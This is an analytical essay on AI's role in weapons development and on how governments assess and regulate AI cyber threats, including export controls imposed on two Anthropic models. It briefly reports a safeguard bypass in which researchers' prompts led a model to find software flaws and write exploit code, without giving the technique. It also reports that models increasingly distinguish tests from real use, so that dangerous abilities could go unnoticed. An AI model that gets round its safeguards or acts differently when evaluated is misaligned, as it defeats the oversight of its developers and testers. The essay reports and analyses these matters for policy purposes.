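In 2023, engineers at a Chinese naval design institute said that an AI system had laid out a warship's electrical system in one day, a job that would take people nearly a year. Even if the claim is accurate, it covers only one part of the design, and building the ship still takes years. In 2025, a chief designer at the Shenyang institute that develops Chinese fighter aircraft said his team was using DeepSeek's models in its research, but did not say how much time this saved.

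The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reports that its researchers tested AI pilots in a modified F-16 and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers could revise the software between flights, which is much faster than altering an airframe. The number of lines shows how much work was done on the software, but DARPA didn't compare the time or cost with a conventional programme.

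Savings from other causes can also be wrongly credited to AI. Anduril claimed in 2024 that its Barracuda missiles take half as long to produce as competing ones, with half the parts and 95% fewer tools. The company sells AI software, but it attributed these savings to a simpler design made largely from commercial parts. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing the cost and production time per missile in the same factory before and after it adopted AI.

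Ukraine offers better evidence about adaptation than about manufacturing. Its forces use around 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. AI that helps a drone navigate or recognise a target is already routine there. Wood and Hamilton (2026) write in *Winning by the Rules* that armed forces in Ukraine can change their drones, software and tactics within days, and that AI models work better after retraining on recent data from the front. Ukraine has a lot of such data. By late 2024 one organisation there had collected about two million hours of drone video.

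Russia is learning in the same way. CSIS considers Russia's V2U drone the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, and says Russia keeps revising it. This is evidence of what the drone can do, but it doesn't show that AI helped to design the V2U or made it cheaper to build.

The Pentagon now wants quantity as much as sophistication. In October 2025, Russia fired about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, nearly 24 for each of the 222 cruise and ballistic missiles it fired. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together, and aims to begin operations in October 2027. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that losses should cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. The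 group that has led the Pentagon's drone effort since late 2025 began with $225 million, and the administration requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027. If Congress provides anything like that amount, manufacturers will have much more reason to find out whether AI lowers their costs.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that countries have not agreed on a definition.

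The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters when it came out (Breaking Defense, 2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Lawyers separately check whether a weapon could be used lawfully, and testers establish what it can do.

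In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. On 24 July, Just Security, a legal and policy website, described the update as pending. Almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton were still working from the 2023 version. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version since. Both earlier versions were public, so the lack of a new one suggests that the Pentagon missed the deadline.

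The update could have large consequences because the most widely used military AI isn't inside a weapon. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven software to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If a person approves each strike, that software doesn't clearly meet the directive's definition. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without an operator. The House Armed Services Committee voted for a version of the annual defence bill that would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

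The Senate committee's June draft went further. It would require a way for people to intervene and take manual control, records of how a system selected its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds, would do much of the checking.

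### From research ability to military advantage

In 2026 AI models proved mathematical theorems that had defeated people for decades, and it is natural to expect weapons research to speed up in the same way. On this view, the country with the best AI researchers, human or artificial, will invent better weapons sooner and gain a decisive lead. CSIS makes a version of this claim about software that coordinates drones, arguing that the first country to build it will have an advantage comparable to being first with the atomic bomb.

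Weapons design is harder for AI than mathematics, which is an unusually favourable case. A proof needs no materials, and a computer can often check it within hours. Engineers have to build a new explosive or engine and test whether it works in heat, dust and vibration. Commercial models are also trained mostly on public text, while the records of how armour fails or how an aircraft looks on radar are secret. A defence laboratory that has these records can give them to a model on a classified network, which favours countries with long experience of making weapons over newcomers.

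Faster research can shorten a weapons programme only so much, because testing and production also take time. A hypothetical missile programme might spend two years on design, three on testing, and four on building a factory and making the first thousand missiles, for a total of nine years. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the programme would take 7.2 years (0.2 + 3 + 4), a fifth less. Better simulations might also remove some of the flight tests. But however much AI sped up research, the programme would still take at least four years unless someone built factories faster, and factories need machine tools, trained workers, and materials such as rocket propellant and rare-earth magnets.

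If an enemy learns to jam a drone, engineers might need seven days to write a software update and one day to test it, which would put the drone back in use after eight days. If writing the update were ten times as fast, the drone would be back in use after 1.7 days. The same improvement in research makes this whole cycle almost five times as fast, and the war in Ukraine suggests that such cycles matter a great deal. So the claim is most convincing for drone software, electronic warfare and cyber operations, and least convincing for warheads, ships and missiles.

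Testing can take away much of that gain. Wood and Hamilton warn that properly evaluating a retrained model may take longer than its supplier needs to produce the next one. If testing took 30 days instead of the one day in the example, AI would shorten the cycle only from 37 days to about 31. An army that tests less would adapt faster but have more accidents, including attacks on its own troops or on civilians. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. That should catch some problems earlier, though the companies could ignore the advice.

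A lead in AI may also be too short to matter in slow programmes. If a rival can download a comparable model six months later, its design work is delayed by six months, which is little in a nine-year programme. The same delay would matter much more in a contest where software is updated every week.

People who expect a larger effect can argue that AI won't be limited to design. It may also plan factories, control robots and discover substitutes for scarce materials, which would shorten the stages that now take longest. This is plausible over a decade or two, and the NNSA's interest in self-improving models for engineering gives it some support. But the argument needs evidence from production, such as a munitions plant that opens in half the usual time or a missile whose price falls year after year, and the published claims about AI include neither.

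The armed forces also have to put into use what researchers produce. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely an army adopts a technology than on who has the most advanced version first. The Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It missed that deadline and by mid-August had said nothing about their progress.

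## How governments judge the threat and act on it

An official threat assessment condenses model tests, incident reports, secret intelligence and expert opinion into a few sentences that a minister or a company's board can act on. Analysts collect the material, judge how reliable each piece is, and consider what it implies about who might attack and how. They state their conclusion using terms with fixed meanings, and officials decide how much of it to publish.

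Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two assessments of AI that show much of how governments judge the threat. The earlier one, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It sorted hackers into three groups and rated each group's intent separately from its capability. It rated intent as "high" for organised criminals and the most capable states, and "opportunistic" for less skilled hackers.

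The analysts then estimated how much AI would help each group at each stage of an attack. They expected it to help less skilled hackers a great deal in tricking people out of their passwords, but not at all in moving through a network after a break-in. The NCSC calls this help "uplift", but its ratings are expert judgements, not results from trials with a comparison group. The analysts also said they were assuming that no major breakthrough in AI would occur during the period, so their forecast might be wrong if one did.

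### What the words of likelihood mean

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, the probability yardstick, which ties each term for likelihood to a range of percentages. The examples below paraphrase judgements in the NCSC's second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

| Term | Chance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
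| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences don't improve |
| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and tools |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI's most significant effect on hacking comes from finding and exploiting flaws |
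| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI keeps making parts of an intrusion more effective |

The everyday meanings of these words can mislead. An "unlikely" event on this scale should happen about three times in ten, but many people would take the word as a reason to stop worrying. American intelligence agencies use a similar scale with different boundaries, where "unlikely" means 20% to 45%.

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how good the evidence is, and so how easily new information might change the estimate. Someone who has examined a coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst who relies on one doubtful informant might think an attack 90% likely, but with low confidence. American rules bar analysts from stating both in the same sentence because readers confuse them. Neither NCSC assessment includes confidence ratings, so outsiders can't tell which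 judgements are based on strong evidence.

### Who makes the judgements

In the United States, CAISI tests models, and the NNSA helps developers with nuclear questions. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and its AI Security Center works with companies to secure their models.

The intelligence agencies under the Director of National Intelligence are responsible for finding out what foreign governments plan to do with AI, which none of these tests can reveal. In NSPM-11, the White House told the director to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and asked the Secretary of State for a strategy to share the findings with allies.

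Britain divides the work in a similar way. UK AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC judges which attackers would use them and for what.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared international assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report lists China among those countries, but not the United States. The panel gives technical comments and doesn't endorse any policy. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, has final responsibility for the text.

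The writers had full control of the content, but they had links to the institutions they wrote about. UK AISI helps to run the secretariat, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed a draft. The writers also relied on existing research. Bengio and colleagues note that relevant data on biological and chemical weapons are often classified, especially where states are using AI, so the writers may lack the best evidence on the most capable actors.

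### "Not years, it is months"

The strongest recent official warning came on 22 June 2026 from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Six cyber security chiefs signed it, including one from the NSA and one from CISA, both American agencies. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipates and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

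It isn't clear what the Five Eyes agencies expected to happen within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 would become broadly available within the year. They might instead have meant that new closed models would surprise everyone. New Zealand's NCSC wrote in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that frontier AI could already find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed. The joint statement contains no test result, incident, likelihood or confidence rating, and CyberScoop noted that it didn't specifically cite secret sources.

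The warning's vagueness matters less because the agencies were asking company boards for ordinary precautions. They wanted companies to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, tighten logins and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new. Most of these steps would benefit a company even if the forecast were wrong, so a vague warning is enough to justify them, though it would be a poor basis for banning a model.

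Later events broadly fit the warning, but it was loose enough to fit many other outcomes too. An open-weight model completed UK AISI's simulated company network exercise in July, and in November Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI attack.

Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in February 2026. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers use AI, but were uncertain whether it had made attacks worse overall. They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing (the use of fake messages to trick people), but that its part in the growth of data theft and ransomware seemed limited.

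Official statements on weapons are fewer and more hesitant than those on cyber threats. The Five Eyes statement and both NCSC assessments cover only cyber threats. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes. Bengio and colleagues found "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to biological and chemical risk. Biological attacks are so rare that analysts have to rely on laboratory trials and paper-based tests, whereas they can study real cyber intrusions every week.

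### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several of the NCSC's forecasts have held up. In January 2024 it thought attackers were unlikely to achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025. The best models could barely manage beginner-level hacking in 2024, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered came in September 2025. The NCSC also expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of attack, and Bengio and colleagues reached the same view two years later.

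The NCSC's forecasts were less accurate about how attackers would come to benefit from AI. In 2024 it expected sophisticated uses to be limited to a few groups with good training data, expertise and money, but the hackers of 2025 used an ordinary commercial programming tool. By May 2025 the NCSC expected most groups to use commercial or open-source models, but it still thought that only highly capable states could fully exploit AI in advanced operations in the near term. Within about a year, criminals were running AI agents against dozens of companies at once.

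The NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in February 2026. The attack that Google described in November may count, depending on whether tools that leave obvious traces are "advanced". Even if it does, the NCSC wasn't necessarily wrong, since it had given such attacks roughly a 30% chance. To test its percentages, someone would have to collect dozens of its forecasts and check whether about 30% of the "unlikely" events happened. Nobody appears to have published such a check for AI forecasts.

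In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. This is one of the most confident forecasts, yet it may be impossible to check. The NCSC said that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that hackers were using AI effectively. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, recorded attacks can also rise because defenders get better at detecting them. Without an estimate of what would have happened without AI, a rise in attacks is weak evidence that AI caused it.

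Assessments also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated network. The test had no defenders, so the result didn't directly contradict them, but anyone still relying on their assessment that summer would have underestimated the models.

### The June order on early access

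In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the White House set up a way for the government to examine models before release:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber ability.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
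4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The tests cover only cyber ability, so a model with exceptional skill in virology but mediocre skill at hacking could fall outside the scheme. CAISI, the government's most visible tester, doesn't appear in this part of the order. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role.

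Taking part is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that he couldn't lawfully have created one without a new act of Congress or an existing legal power, which the order doesn't invoke.

The White House cited no test result or incident in the order. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to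 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises both questions. A restriction on sharing could matter a great deal to Britain, because UK AISI can test an American company's model before release only if the company provides it.

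### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the voluntary order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive work. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

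Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The law firm also reports that Anthropic complained it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that lost its product. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write it.

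If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability, because they could have used a weaker model than Fable 5 for the same job. However, Anthropic chose the comparison and had a strong interest in this result. Officials may also have worried that the technique would work on more dangerous requests, which the comparison couldn't rule out because it covered only the reported flaws.

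Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means that a product reaches people the controls are meant to exclude. The word "now" suggests that the new classifier changed the department's assessment, but outsiders cannot check this from Lutnick's phrase. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards extremely strong, it is hard to see why the models had to be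 withdrawn.

The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to an arbitrary system that acts after the fact. At the time, the government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation. This made a written explanation of the order more necessary, though it doesn't show that the order was a reprisal.

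Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating such bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. A shared scale wouldn't settle who does the scoring, but it would at least make disagreements between officials and companies more specific.

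### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group. It was the first such request to an American company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got access at first (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

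Accounts differ on who chose the participants. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. But Quartz (2026) quotes a staff memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was approving access customer by customer. Approving each customer is much closer to licensing than being notified of who is taking part.

The government's stated reason was to test new models' security before wider release, but it doesn't appear to have published any results. OpenAI published its own results in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). On ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's code, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview while producing a third as much text. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded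 that the model was below the "Critical" level on its own danger scale, but warned that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model.

Those results support some caution, since Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, but they don't show that 20 customers was the right limit. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but objected to making it the normal process, because it keeps useful tools from defenders as well as attackers.

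OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market, which must have made refusal look risky. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the new arrangements voluntary "in name only", and the events of June support that description.

### Testing methods and outside auditors

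In NSPM-11, the White House gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. It asked for publication only "where appropriate", and it is unclear whether they met the deadline.

These methods are meant to check whether the AI systems that agencies use are reliable and secure, and stay so after updates. The cyber tests in Executive Order 14409 have a different purpose. Standard methods would let one agency rely on another's results instead of repeating the work, which could shorten the wait for new models on classified networks. Fudan University observes that the Biden administration had put more emphasis on testing through civilian institutions, so the choice of agencies is also a change.

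Outside auditing may produce more public evidence, but it has barely begun. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. An audit of controls would also show whether a company follows its procedures, but not how dangerous its model is.

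### The argument over secrecy

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks its AI policy went within weeks from "implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque" (The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith", without evidence that outsiders can verify. Companies also can't plan a launch around a threshold that is kept secret from them.

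Officials have good reasons to keep some details of their AI tests secret. Publishing the attack tasks would show hackers what works, and it would also spoil the tests because the tasks would end up in training data. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes security officials who fear that AI will empower the state's enemies, and regards their recent moves as improvised rather than malicious.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they don't explain why the White House wouldn't disclose when the framework would start. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a reasonable compromise: keep the detailed tests classified, but publish a measure of computing power or capability that developers can use to judge whether to expect a review. CAISI and UK AISI already publish scores, margins of error and comparisons with other models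 while keeping some tests private. The Commerce Department could have released the same information about Fable 5 without revealing how to hack.

### Who gains from alarm or reassurance

Almost everyone who supplies evidence has a stake in how people read it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, a claim that helps sell it to defenders. It also says Fable 5 offers attackers nothing unique, a claim that helped get it back on sale. Both claims could be true, because the two models have different safeguards. Cyber agencies win budgets and attention when the threat looks serious, and officials who have just banned a model would find it awkward to learn that the danger was small.

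A company's interest in a claim is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though the claim may still be true. Government testers can do this, but they depend on the companies for access. In June Anthropic promised them earlier access, staff, computing power and tests that they could apply across the industry. This help should make their work better and faster, but it could also let one company's ideas about danger shape how the government judges its competitors.

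Repeating a test may not be enough if the model behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Outside testers would have the same problem as the developer unless they could make the test indistinguishable from real use.

### Capability without intent

A model's test score measures what someone could do with the model, but not whether anyone wants to do it. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 depends entirely on capability. The NCSC's 2024 assessment was better in this respect because it rated the intent of each group of attackers and considered what AI would add to their existing skills.

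Leaving intent out of a threat assessment probably does little harm for cyberattacks, since plenty of criminals already want to carry them out. But very few people want to kill at random, so an agency that treated every improvement in AI models' virology scores as an equal increase in the threat of biological weapons would exaggerate it. The agency would also need evidence about who is trying to make such weapons. That evidence may matter most, but it is the hardest to publish because it usually comes from secret intelligence.

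### Acting before there is proof

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late.

A simple calculation shows how much proof a delay should require. Suppose that holding back a model for a month costs its users $100 million, and that a major attack using it would cost $10 billion:

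- If the delay would certainly prevent the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above $100 million ÷ $10 billion = 1%.
- If attackers could usually do the same with another model, so that the delay would prevent only one such attack in ten, the chance has to be above 10%.
- If every attacker could simply switch to another model, no probability of attack would justify the delay.

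Officials who restrict a model therefore don't need to prove that an attack is coming, and even an "unlikely" one could be reason enough. But they do need evidence that the restriction would make a difference. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic's comparison with older models addressed exactly that question, and the government published no answer. (The calculation also leaves out the harm to defenders who lose the model, which could raise the bar considerably.)

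Officials can reverse mistakes with closed models. The Commerce Department withdrew access to Fable 5 and restored it within three weeks. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so officials would have to judge it before release, when they know least about it. The voluntary framework does not let them require this, and developers in China have little reason to take part.
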